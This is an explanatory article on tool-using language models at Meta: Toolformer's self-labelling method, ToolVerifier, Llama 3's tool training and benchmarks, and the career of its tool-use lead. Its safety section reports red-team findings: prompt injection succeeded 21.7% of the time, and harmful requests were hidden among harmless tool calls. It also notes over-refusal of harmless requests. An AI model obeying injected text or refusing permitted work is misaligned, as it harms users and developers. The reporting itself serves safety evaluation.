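# Meta's London AI researchers and tool-using language models: Toolformer, Llama 3 and AI research agents

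## The London group and the problem of giving language models tools

A language model is a computer program trained to continue text. Tool use means connecting the model to other programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a Python interpreter, so that it can request results instead of guessing them. Between October 2021 and May 2025, Roberta Raileanu, a researcher at Meta in London, worked with colleagues on tool use and agents. Agents are language models that work through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The group's work includes the training method Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues presented in *Toolformer* (2023); the tool use built into Llama 3, a family of models Meta released in 2024; and MLGym, a 2025 test of how well agents do machine-learning research.

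### What a language model does, and where it fails

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's LaMDA models, which had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and were trained on 2.81 trillion tokens of text.

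Training uses real text, in which the next token is already known. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the average loss falls. Researchers call this training self-supervised because the answers come from the text and nobody has to label anything.

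Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) describe the usual order of training, first on general text, then on prompts paired with good answers, and then to fit the model to users' preferences. Few-shot prompting takes less computation and steers a model without changing its parameters, by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no examples.

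Language models of the early 2020s wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in arithmetic. A model answers a sum the way it finishes a sentence, by generating likely tokens. This works for 2 + 2 because the answer appears many times in the training text. It works for two long numbers only if the model has learned a general procedure for addition. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could not add numbers larger than those in its training, even after examples that showed every step.

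A language model's training text stops at some date, so its parameters hold nothing about later events. The model also has no clock, so it cannot work out today's date or how long ago something happened. It still produces an answer, because some token is always the most likely, and the answer is often plausible but false. This is usually called hallucination.

Larger models did not solve all of these problems. Mialon and colleagues describe a model that correctly gives a celebrity's dates of birth and death but then gets the age wrong. In the experiments they cite, this gap between knowing the parts and combining them did not narrow as models grew. They blame the basic design, in which one set of parameters has to store everything and the model sees only a limited stretch of text at a time.

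### From a tool call to an agent

One example in the Toolformer paper is a sentence about 1,400 participants, of whom 400 passed a test. When the model reaches the point where a percentage belongs, it writes an opening marker and Calculator(400 / 1400) instead of generating the percentage directly. This gives the name of the tool and its input. The model then writes an arrow to signal that a result should follow.

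At the arrow, ordinary software stops the model and passes 400 / 1400 to a calculator, which rounds to two decimal places and returns 0.29. The software pastes 0.29 into the text with a closing marker and starts the model again. With the number now in the text, the model can easily predict "29%". The model writes the request in an agreed format but does not run the calculator itself.

A language model acts as an agent when it works in a loop rather than making a single tool call. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again until the task is done. Plaat and colleagues also include interaction with other agents in their definition of an agentic model, but the loop alone is enough to describe the Meta work. The loop also creates a new difficulty, because a mistake at one step becomes part of the text the model uses to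 choose the next.

### Teaching tool use before Toolformer

Training on general text alone does not teach a model which tools are connected to it or what format they require. Before 2023, researchers supplied this information through human demonstrations, through task-specific prompts, or by training a model on its own successful attempts.

OpenAI's WebGPT relied on human demonstrations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser and recorded people using it to answer questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page, and it replied with one command: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, go back or stop. The software executed the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of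 earlier steps. When the browsing ended, the model composed an answer from the passages it had quoted. WebGPT was already an agent in the sense used here, more than a year before Toolformer.

Training took a lot of human work, including about 6,000 demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and used the comparisons to train a second model that scored answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Selecting answers by score helped a good deal, since judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained on demonstrations alone 68% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around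 common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true but 54% were both true and informative, which was below human performance.

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA similarly. They gave crowdworkers a search system, a translator and a calculator, asked them to research factual claims, and trained the model to mimic their research. They then measured what share of the responses that made claims about the outside world were supported by authoritative sources. Increasing model size alone left LaMDA far below people on this measure. Fine-tuning with access to tools improved it significantly, though still not to the human level. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that a response can repeat its source faithfully and still be wrong because the source is wrong.

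Demonstrations are expensive, and each new tool needs new ones. Schick and colleagues also objected that what people find useful to look up may not be what helps a model.

Prompting avoids most of that cost. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues prompted a model with a few examples that alternate reasoning with actions. They enlarged the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. The model can act, for instance by searching Wikipedia, or write down a thought, which changes nothing outside the text but helps it choose the next action. Such prompts are easy to write because people just type their thoughts above the actions they took.

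Why ReAct prompting works is less clear. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that its success on planning tasks came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from alternating thought and action or from the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms affected performance. If that is right, the examples served more as a template to copy than as a demonstration of how to reason, at least for planning.

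Gao and colleagues used prompts differently in *PAL* (2022). Their model turned a word problem into a short program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. Mialon and colleagues collected results for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 19.7% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 63.1% when the examples in its prompt showed the intermediate steps. Adding a calculator raised this to 65.4%, and PAL reached 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing out the steps. The calculator added very little, and handing over the whole computation as a program added rather more.

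Prompting has limits, however. The examples must fit into the text the model can take in at once, results depend on which examples are chosen and even on their order, and the model loses the skill when the prompt is removed. ReAct and PAL also assume that someone knows in advance which tool the task needs.

The remaining method was self-training. *TALM* (Parisi et al., 2022) started from a few demonstrations of tool use and had the model produce more examples. The general approach, which Mialon and colleagues call bootstrapping, is to let the model attempt a task, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune on the rest. Parisi et al. found that models with tools clearly outperformed models of the same size without them, and could handle questions and mathematics problems unlike those in training, where the others failed. But this approach needs a task with known answers,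 and TALM fine-tuned the model separately for each task. In the later *Tool-R0* (2026), one model invents tasks, another solves them with tools, and both improve without any human demonstrations.

None of these methods provided a way to judge whether a tool call was useful in ordinary text, where there is no question or correct answer to check. Toolformer did this by measuring whether a call lowered the model's own loss.

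### The 2023 survey

Raileanu and twelve other Meta AI researchers wrote the survey *Augmented Language Models*, and six of the thirteen also co-wrote Toolformer. Mialon and colleagues released the survey in February 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year. It is a useful record of what the group thought it was doing, though hardly a neutral one, since its authors were competing in the field they reviewed.

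The survey's main idea is that reasoning and tool use both give the model more helpful text before it predicts the next token. The model writes this text itself when it reasons, by breaking a problem into smaller ones, and gets it from outside when it calls a tool. The survey defines a tool as an external module whose output enters the model's text, and an action as a call that affects the virtual or physical world and whose result the model then observes. Mialon and colleagues stress that tool calls and actions are alike for the model, since code that does a sum and code that moves a robotic arm are both text. For this reason, they expected "important advances" towards autonomous agents.

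They also saw a cost. An ordinary language model can state the probability of the next token directly. Once tools are available, that probability depends on every call the model might have made first:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(call) × p(next token | text, call)

The sum runs over all possible calls, and there may be far too many to compute. Such a system still predicts tokens, but Mialon and colleagues doubted that it was a language model in the traditional sense, so they called it an augmented language model.

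They listed several practical open problems, including when a model should use a tool. It should not call one to learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and it certainly should to compute 213443 to the power of 344, but the cases in between were unclear. They thought a calculator obviously makes a model more reliable, but found "surprisingly little evidence" that retrieving documents does, partly because the web contains so much that is untrue. They also warned that an answer backed by a tool may look more trustworthy than it is, and that some tools let a model act with no person checking.

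They were cautious about long tasks, and gave writing a research paper as an example of one that such models might fail at, since it requires keeping track of the whole argument while results and ideas change. Two years later, Raileanu and others at Meta were testing agents on machine-learning research.

### The people and the laboratory

FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) is the laboratory that Yann LeCun founded at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. Raileanu first worked at its London site as an intern in the summer of 2019. She took a degree in astrophysics at Princeton and then a doctorate at New York University in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Much of her early research concerned game-like worlds that change on every attempt, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. Several of the projects she supervised at FAIR in 2022 already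 dealt with language models, including one on generalising to new tools and one on database queries.

Raileanu joined FAIR in October 2021. Her CV from around spring 2023 lists her there, at 1 Rathbone Square in London. A later CV lists her at another London address in GenAI, the product organisation that built Llama 3. It gives 2021 as the start of her time at Meta but doesn't date the move to GenAI, which must have happened between spring 2023 and early 2025. Raileanu writes on her web page that she started and led the tool-use team for Llama 3, then led a team working on agents for AI research.

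Raileanu left for Google DeepMind in May 2025. Since October 2025 she has led its Open-Endedness team, which works on systems that keep learning new skills. Her newest CV, which includes an entry for 2026, still lists both posts as current.

The evidence of a London base is thinner for most of Raileanu's Toolformer co-authors. Toolformer lists their affiliation as "FAIR, Meta", with no city, and adds Universitat Pompeu Fabra for Roberto Dessì, so it does not establish where Timo Schick, Jane Dwivedi-Yu, Maria Lomeli, Eric Hambro or Nicola Cancedda worked. Hambro had written a paper with Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel, who supervised her at FAIR London in 2019, so London is plausible for him but unconfirmed. Toolformer is best described as a FAIR paper with at least one author in London.

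In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in its AI division, including jobs at FAIR. According to R&D World, at least 318 of the cuts were at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Neither figure shows how many researchers FAIR lost in London.

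## Toolformer: a model that labels its own training data with tool calls

Timo Schick and seven colleagues released Toolformer in February 2023. The name refers to both a training method that needs very few human examples and the model they trained with it. The language model writes tool calls into ordinary web text, software runs them, and the calls that make the following words easier to predict become training data. Schick was the first author and Raileanu the fourth. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, added Eric Hambro as a ninth author.

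### Making the training data

Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and took their text from CCNet, a large collection of web pages. They connected the model to five tools. The calculator handles the four basic operations, and the calendar returns the current date. A search engine finds short passages in Wikipedia by matching keywords, and a translation model turns phrases from other languages into English. The last tool, Atlas, is another language model, which looks up documents and answers factual questions.

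The first step is to find places where a tool call might help. For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with an instruction and a few examples. One example inserts the question "Where was Joe Biden born?" just before "Scranton" in the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania". The researchers gave GPT-J this prompt followed by a web text, and software calculated how likely GPT-J was to start a call at each position in the text. By default, the software keeps up to five positions where that probability is above 5%, and GPT-J generates up to five calls at each.

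Software then runs every call and filters the results. For the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City", GPT-J might generate one call to look up Pittsburgh's other name and another to look up its country. The answer "Steel City" helps to predict the end of the sentence and "United States" doesn't, so the software keeps only the first call.

The software inserts each surviving call and its result into the text, right before the words they help to predict. The researchers then fine-tune GPT-J on these texts. The rest of the wording stays the same, which matters because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage a model's general ability. With its calls turned off, Toolformer predicted ordinary text as well as a GPT-J fine-tuned on the same pages without calls.

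Good calculator calls are rare in web text, so Schick and colleagues dropped the 5% minimum and tried up to 20 positions per text, with up to ten calls at each. They used only pages that looked promising, such as those with three numbers close together where one can be calculated from the other two. For the calendar, they needed a date that matched when each page was written, so they took it from the page's address, which worked for about 18% of pages.

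### How the filter measures a useful call

The filter compares how well GPT-J predicts the text with and without the result of a call. Take a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ and a call at position i. The loss is

L(z) = − Σ w(j − i) × ln p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n

Here z is any extra text that GPT-J reads first. The weights w are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the five tokens starting at position i, and zero after that, so a call has to help GPT-J predict the tokens that come right after it.

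The filter uses two versions of this loss:

- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no extra text at all and one with the call but no result.

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the researchers choose. The comparison includes the call without its result so that the filter measures only what the result adds, since the query itself can contain useful words. For example, a search for the meaning of red on Ghana's flag makes words about flags easier to predict even before the search returns anything.

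During this test, z goes in front of the whole text rather than at position i. GPT-J has not yet been trained on text with calls in the middle, so inserting z there would make its predictions worse.

Suppose a calculator result raises the probability of the next token from 0.05 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The token's log-probability rises by ln(0.9/0.05) = ln(18) ≈ 2.89. The next token has a weight of 1/3, so the weighted gain is about 0.96. This passes a threshold of 0.5 but falls just short of 1.0.

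Schick and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 for search, question answering and the calendar, and 0.5 for the calculator and translation, which would otherwise have had too few examples. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the number of calculator examples from 994 to 3,680, whereas Wikipedia search had 60,974 at 1.0.

To pass the threshold of 1.0, a result that helps only with the next token must make that token about 20 times more likely. To pass 0.5, it must make the token about 4.5 times more likely. Neither is possible if GPT-J already gave the right token a probability of one half. The filter therefore selects places where this model is very unsure, so the examples carry some information about when to call a tool as well as how.

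The scores Schick and colleagues published for real calls mostly look sensible. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08, because Atlas returned 6,853 km and the page went on to give the same figure. A call that divided 85 patients by 23, where 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. But on a self-help page, a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a rock single. A calendar call that the researchers judged useful scored only 0.33. They thought a little noise might help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

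Also, the filter measures whether a result agrees with the page, not whether it is true, so it will usually reject a correct calculation if the page's author got the sum wrong.

### Results

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer zero-shot against GPT-J, Toolformer with tool calls disabled, and much larger models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests.

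| Test | Task | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Fill in a missing fact | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv | Mathematical word problems | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Web Questions | Factual questions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset | Questions about dates | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

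Toolformer's most convincing gain is in mathematics. It solved almost three times as many ASDiv problems as GPT-3 and clearly outperformed it on two similar tests. Some of the improvement came from the training, since Toolformer did twice as well as GPT-J even with its tool calls disabled. Schick and colleagues suspect that it learned some arithmetic from the worked calculations in its training data.

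But the comparison with GPT-3 is less impressive than it looks. Toolformer used the original GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, on tests that consisted only of an instruction. The grading also took the first number in each answer, unless the answer contained an equation. A model that wrote out its working could therefore fail even if it ended at the right number, although writing out the steps had helped most in the GSM8K results that Mialon and colleagues collected. The ASDiv result shows that a small model with a calculator beats a large one without a calculator under these conditions, but GPT-3 may have been able to solve more than 14% of the problems.

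On T-REx, Toolformer sent nearly all of the questions to Atlas, itself a strong trained model. For these tests, Schick and colleagues used a larger version of Atlas than the one that had helped make the training data. Much of the 53.5% therefore comes from Atlas, which the other models could not use. Toolformer's own contribution was to generate a good question at the right point and use the answer.

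The researchers turned Atlas off for the question-answering tests because it would have made the questions trivial. With Wikipedia search instead, Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3 on all three tests, trailing by 17 points on TriviaQA. The researchers blamed the search engine, which often returned poor matches, and Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed search.

Results on questions in other languages were mixed. Translation calls raised Toolformer's score in all six languages, but fine-tuning on CCNet had lowered it in some, perhaps because CCNet differs from GPT-J's original training text. Toolformer scored higher than plain GPT-J in Spanish (20.6% to 15.2%) but lower in Arabic (3.7% to 8.2%).

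The calendar accounts for all of the gain on Dateset, a test the researchers built from questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. It did not help on TempLAMA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of those questions. The best approach would have been to get the date and then ask Atlas about that date, but the software allowed only one call per question.

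Schick and colleagues also applied the method to four smaller models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Most tools began to help only at about 775 million parameters. Wikipedia search helped even below that size, possibly because it is easier to use.

### How far the model decides for itself

Schick and colleagues wanted a model that decides for itself "when and how to use which tool". The evidence that Toolformer can judge when to use a tool is weaker than a reader would expect from its headline scores.

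In the researchers' ordinary decoding, the software always picks the most likely next token, so it opens a call only when the marker that starts one ranks first. For the scores above, the software opened a call whenever that marker was among the ten most likely tokens. The researchers also reported results under stricter settings.

| A call opens if the marker is | T-REx questions with a call | T-REx score | Web Questions with a call | Web Questions score |
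|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| The likeliest token | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| Among the three likeliest | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| Among the ten likeliest | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

On T-REx, the model called a tool on 40% of the questions under ordinary decoding and still got most of the benefit of tool use. With no tools available, it got 34.9% of all questions right. It got 44.3% right among those it answered without calling a tool, so it was using tools on the harder ones. This selectivity disappeared at looser decoding settings.

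When the model could choose whether to call a tool on Web Questions, it hardly ever did, and it gained 0.4 points. Nearly all the improvement came from a setting in which the researchers made it call a tool every time, which is a useful result but not one where the model decided when to call.

The evidence that Toolformer learned which tool to use is stronger. It picked the calculator for 97.9% of the mathematics problems, even when the software pushed it to call a tool. The choice was a little easier on the factual tests because the researchers had removed either Atlas or Wikipedia search.

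### Limits of the method

Schick and colleagues reported several limitations of Toolformer. It could not pass the result of one tool to another, because they had generated the calls for each tool separately and the training data contained no examples of chained calls. It also could not browse search results or refine a search, which WebGPT could already do. Small changes in the wording of a question could change whether it called a tool. It did not account for how much computation a call required, so it treated a query to a large model the same as simple arithmetic.

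The method also needs a lot of text. Processing more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator examples. The researchers suggested repeating the process, so that a model that had already learned to write calls could produce better ones.

### Later tests of the idea

GPT-J was a weak model even by the standards of 2023, and better models need simple tools less. For the NeurIPS version of the paper, Schick and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA, a newer model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and found that weaker tools such as the Wikipedia search no longer helped. They also found that having a strong model write and score the calls improved the results.

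Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, did without the few examples that Toolformer needed. They described a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and had it answer questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K. As in earlier bootstrapping, they then fine-tuned it on its correct attempts, both with and without tools.

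The results on their final tests were modest. The trained model scored higher than the original model without tools on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects (35.3% against 31.6%), and on TriviaQA (78.9% against 77.5%). It scored lower on GSM8K (61.3% against 63.2%) and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google (40.6% against 41.1%). Tools can hardly explain the gain on TriviaQA, because the trained model used them for only 7% of its questions.

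Training only on the attempts that used a tool was much worse. The model learned to call tools but not when to answer without them. In Luo and colleagues' preliminary tests, it called a tool on three quarters of the GSM8K problems and solved 48.6% of them, while the original model without tools solved 66.9%.

*ToolBridge* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stayed closer to Toolformer's method but used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to write the calls. The model inserted short Python programs into existing question-and-answer data, and the researchers kept an example only if the program's output appeared in the text that followed, which left about 178,000 examples. This check is cruder than Toolformer's comparison of losses, but both assume that a good call helps predict the text that follows.

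They also trained a control model on the same text with the calls removed, to separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra training. On Web Questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 21.2% before this training, 37.7% after training on the text alone and 39.9% after training on the text with calls, so nearly all of the improvement came without the tools. On GSM8K the three scores were 52.3%, 53.4% and 55.8%. The tools helped far more on questions that Jin and colleagues designed to need exact computation, such as finding the next prime after a large number, where the scores were about 7%, 21% and 69%.

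The same division between tasks appears in Toolformer's results. In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that Toolformer outscored GPT-J by an average of 30.4 points in mathematics, 14.7 in filling in facts, 13.0 in questions about time and 5.8 in question answering, but scored 0.2 points lower on multilingual questions. Their explanation is that a calculator does something language models are bad at, whereas a translation tool is another language model, and usually a smaller one.

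They also compared these gains with the computation required, and called mathematics the most efficient use of the method. Their own figures don't really support this. Mathematics had the largest gain, but it also took the most training, at about 3,864 million tokens. Questions about time took about 509 million tokens and improved more than three times as much per training token.

Newer systems still have difficulty deciding when to call a tool. *ToolGate* (2026) compared the preferred answer of an agent that works with images and text just before and just after each tool call. The call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time, made a right one wrong 9.9% of the time, and left the answer unchanged the other 78.3% of the time. Some of the calls that changed nothing may have helped at a later step, which this measurement would miss, but an extra filter cut calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02.

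Newer work gives some support to Toolformer's central idea of keeping tool calls that help a model, rather than any that precede a correct answer. *OpenVisTool* (2026) trained one model on tool-use examples selected for how much they helped and another on examples selected only for correct answers. It then showed a third model the calls and results that each produced, without the reasoning or final answers. The first model's calls and results were consistently more helpful to the third model.

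### Toolformer's place in the field

Researchers have kept Toolformer's format more than its way of making data. Wang and colleagues credit it with the basic pattern of writing tool calls as text, although LaMDA and TALM had done much the same a year earlier. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych write that teaching models to call tools "began as a data problem" with Toolformer, but that later collections relied on synthetic data rather than a model annotating its own text. Luo and colleagues give a practical reason for the change: outside researchers often can't get the text a model was trained on, so they have a more advanced model write the examples.

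Surveys from 2026 treat Toolformer as an early step. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, divide the field into prompting, training on examples and learning from rewards, and call Toolformer "a representative starting point" for self-supervised data in the second group. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also places it among the early fine-tuning methods, before the field turned to reinforcement learning. *Tool-R0*, one of the reinforcement learning methods, raised the average tool-calling score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 23 points. Meta turned to human annotators when it built tool use into Llama 3.

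## Tool use in Llama 3

Toolformer could call only the tools it was trained to use. A commercial assistant also has to call tools that were not in its training data, because developers keep adding new tools and changing the inputs of old ones. Meta researchers worked on this problem first in ToolVerifier, a small internship project, and then in Llama 3.

### ToolVerifier: choosing between unfamiliar tools

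*TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) splits a tool call into two decisions, which tool to use and what input to give it. Dheeraj Mekala was an intern at FAIR, and three co-authors, Raileanu, Lomeli and Dwivedi-Yu, had worked on Toolformer.

To train a model to make the first decision, the researchers wrote descriptions of eight imaginary tools and had Llama models write more. They deliberately included near-duplicates, such as one tool that lists car dealers by price range and another that finds them by car model and distance. None of the tools had to work, since the model only practised choosing between descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the resulting 555 examples, which covered 173 tools.

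The fine-tuned model reads a request and picks a tool from a list of names and descriptions. Software then removes that tool from the list and the model picks again, which gives two candidates. The chat version of Llama 2 writes and answers a question that separates them, such as whether the user cares about the price or the model of the car. The fine-tuned model makes its final choice with this answer added to the request. For each of the tool's inputs, two models each propose a value, and the chat model chooses between them in a multiple-choice question.

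Mekala and colleagues tested ToolVerifier on 420 requests with 17 real tools for weather, cat pictures, home searches and travel booking. A call counted as correct only if it got exactly the same response as the reference call. The method succeeded on 89.5% of the requests. The paper's headline improvement of 22% matches ToolVerifier's 22-point lead over a prompting method that scored 67.6%. The best prompting method scored 76.4%, 13 points below ToolVerifier.

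The self-checks accounted for 8 points of the final score. Checking only the choice of tool added 2.1 points and checking only the inputs added 5.7, so wrong inputs were the bigger problem. They were an even bigger problem for NexusRaven-V2, a rival model trained to use tools, which chose the right tool 93.8% of the time but produced a correct call only 50.7% of the time. ToolVerifier also had an advantage in filling in the inputs, because its prompt for that step included three worked examples of the chosen tool, so only its choice of tool was zero-shot.

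### How Meta trained Llama 3

Meta's Llama Team described its models, which have 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta added tool use in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but only to the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team cites ToolVerifier on the difficulty of generating varied training data, but its account of tool training doesn't include a self-check like ToolVerifier's.

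Llama 3 has three built-in tools. It uses Brave Search for recent events and specific facts, a Python interpreter for calculations and uploaded files, and Wolfram Alpha for mathematics and science. Developers switch the tools on or off in the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation.

The Llama Team writes that, unlike Toolformer, it relied on human annotations and preferences to teach Llama 3 to use tools. It first taught the model the basics with synthetic data from earlier versions of Llama 3, so that the annotators would have less to correct.

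For the simplest examples, Llama 3 wrote a user request that needed a tool, such as a question about something that happened after its training data ended. It then wrote the tool call, software ran the call, and Llama 3 wrote an answer from the result. The Llama Team removed about 30% of these examples because the call would not run or the format was wrong. This check was looser than Toolformer's filter, but the team started from requests designed to need a tool, while Toolformer started from ordinary web pages.

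Each request in the next set needed at least two tool calls. Llama 3 solved them by alternating reasoning and tool calls, as in ReAct. These solutions provided the examples of chained calls that Toolformer's training data lacked. The finished model can write a plan, call several tools in order and reason about each result. In other examples, the model had to summarise, debug or analyse uploaded files of twelve types, including spreadsheets, PDFs and Python code.

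Human annotators then worked through conversations one message at a time, choosing the better of two possible messages from the model. If both had major problems, they edited one. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. An answer that uses tools can take several messages, and working message by message let annotators judge a tool call separately from the model's reasoning about its result. They could not rank or edit what the tools returned.

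The annotators' work became harder as Llama 3 improved. They began with single requests, moved on to conversations, and ended with data analysis and multi-step tasks. The later examples included tasks with more than three steps and tool calls that did not give a satisfying answer. The examples with unsatisfying calls addressed one of Toolformer's main weaknesses, its inability to recover from a failed search.

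To train Llama 3's abilities, the team fine-tuned the model on good examples and then used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. For most abilities, they also used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and a second model selects the best for further training. They left out rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gain on their benchmarks.

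The Llama Team also trained Llama 3 not to call tools when it didn't need them. They added easy math and general knowledge questions to the training data, with answers that used no tools even though the system prompt had enabled them. Some of these questions came from TriviaQA and Web Questions, although Toolformer had scored highest on Web Questions when it called a tool for every question. The team did not report how often the finished model still made unnecessary calls.

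Function calling, where the prompt describes a tool the model may never have seen, needed different data. The team took real function calls and their definitions from the Stack, a large collection of source code, and removed functions that would not run or had no documentation. Llama 3 then wrote a user request to fit each call, so the correct call was known from the start. The examples included nested calls, where the result of one function is the input to another, and parallel calls, which do not depend on each other. For longer conversations, several copies of Llama 3 in different roles generated the tools, user requests, calls and responses.

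The Llama 3 paper does not compare human annotation with Toolformer's filter, or show how much the annotators contributed beyond the synthetic data. Meta's use of human annotation therefore shows what a large product team found practical, but not that Toolformer's method would have failed at this scale.

### Results on tool use

The Llama Team tested zero-shot function calling on four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct calls, with 95% confidence intervals.

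| Model | BFCL | Nexus | API-Bank | API-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 88.5 ± 1.5 | 58.7 ± 4.1 | 92.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 ± 1.9 | 56.1 ± 4.2 | 91.3 ± 2.8 | 41.4 ± 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 45.7 ± 4.2 | 92.6 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.9 ± 1.7 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 36.3 ± 2.2 |

On the first three benchmarks, the 405B model was level with the best models of mid-2024. It had the highest score on Nexus, but its lead over GPT-4o was within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leads on BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and API-Bank were also within the margin of error.

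The exception is API-Bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost 25 points higher than Llama 3 405B, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model in general, scored slightly higher. The 8B model scored only 8.2%. The Llama Team included these scores in its table but discussed only the other three benchmarks in the text.

These tests provide little information about the built-in tools, which took most of the human work. To evaluate these tools, the team collected 2,000 requests that involved running code, drawing plots or using uploaded files, and asked people to compare the 405B model's responses with GPT-4o's. Llama 3 won clearly on plots and on code that involved neither plots nor files, but lost on uploaded files. GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's Assistants API, which has its own software for running code and reading files, so some of the differences may have come from the software around the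 models.

### Safety tests

Tools give a model new ways to cause harm, and the Llama Team said these risks are hard to mitigate fully. Its main safety test for tools covered search and measured how often the 405B model helped with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that resembled them. The model was significantly safer than one unnamed competitor but refused slightly more harmless requests. The test was internal to Meta, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

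Llama 3 did less well in the tests of code execution. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of prompts meant to make it run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. Prompt injection attacks, which use text in the model's input meant to override its instructions, succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time in testing. Search makes this weakness more serious because it can add web pages written by strangers to the model's input.

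Testers who tried to break the model's safeguards also found attacks specific to tools. Some early versions could carry out a harmful request if it was hidden among several harmless tool calls.

Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and responses, partly to deal with such cases. It caught 88% of the unsafe examples that involved tools but wrongly flagged 17.6% of the safe ones, compared with 4% for ordinary English text. A developer using it would have had to accept many false alarms or leave some tool use unscreened.

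The team also tested whether the models could carry out a cyberattack as agents. The 70B model made 20 attempts and the 405B model made 23. Both found services on the target network, but neither broke in.

### Who did the work, and where it went

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not say who developed Llama 3's tool use or in which city. Its alphabetical list of core contributors, who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, includes Raileanu but gives no roles. The list also includes Thomas Scialom, another Toolformer author, and Grégoire Mialon, the first author of the 2023 survey.

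The evidence that Raileanu led the tool-use team is her own web page and her CV, which calls her "Tool Use Lead". Air Street Press' *Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind at RAAIS*, a notice for a 2026 conference, credits her research on tool use and agents with shaping Llama 3. This is consistent with her account, but it is weak corroboration because speakers often supply the details in their biographies.

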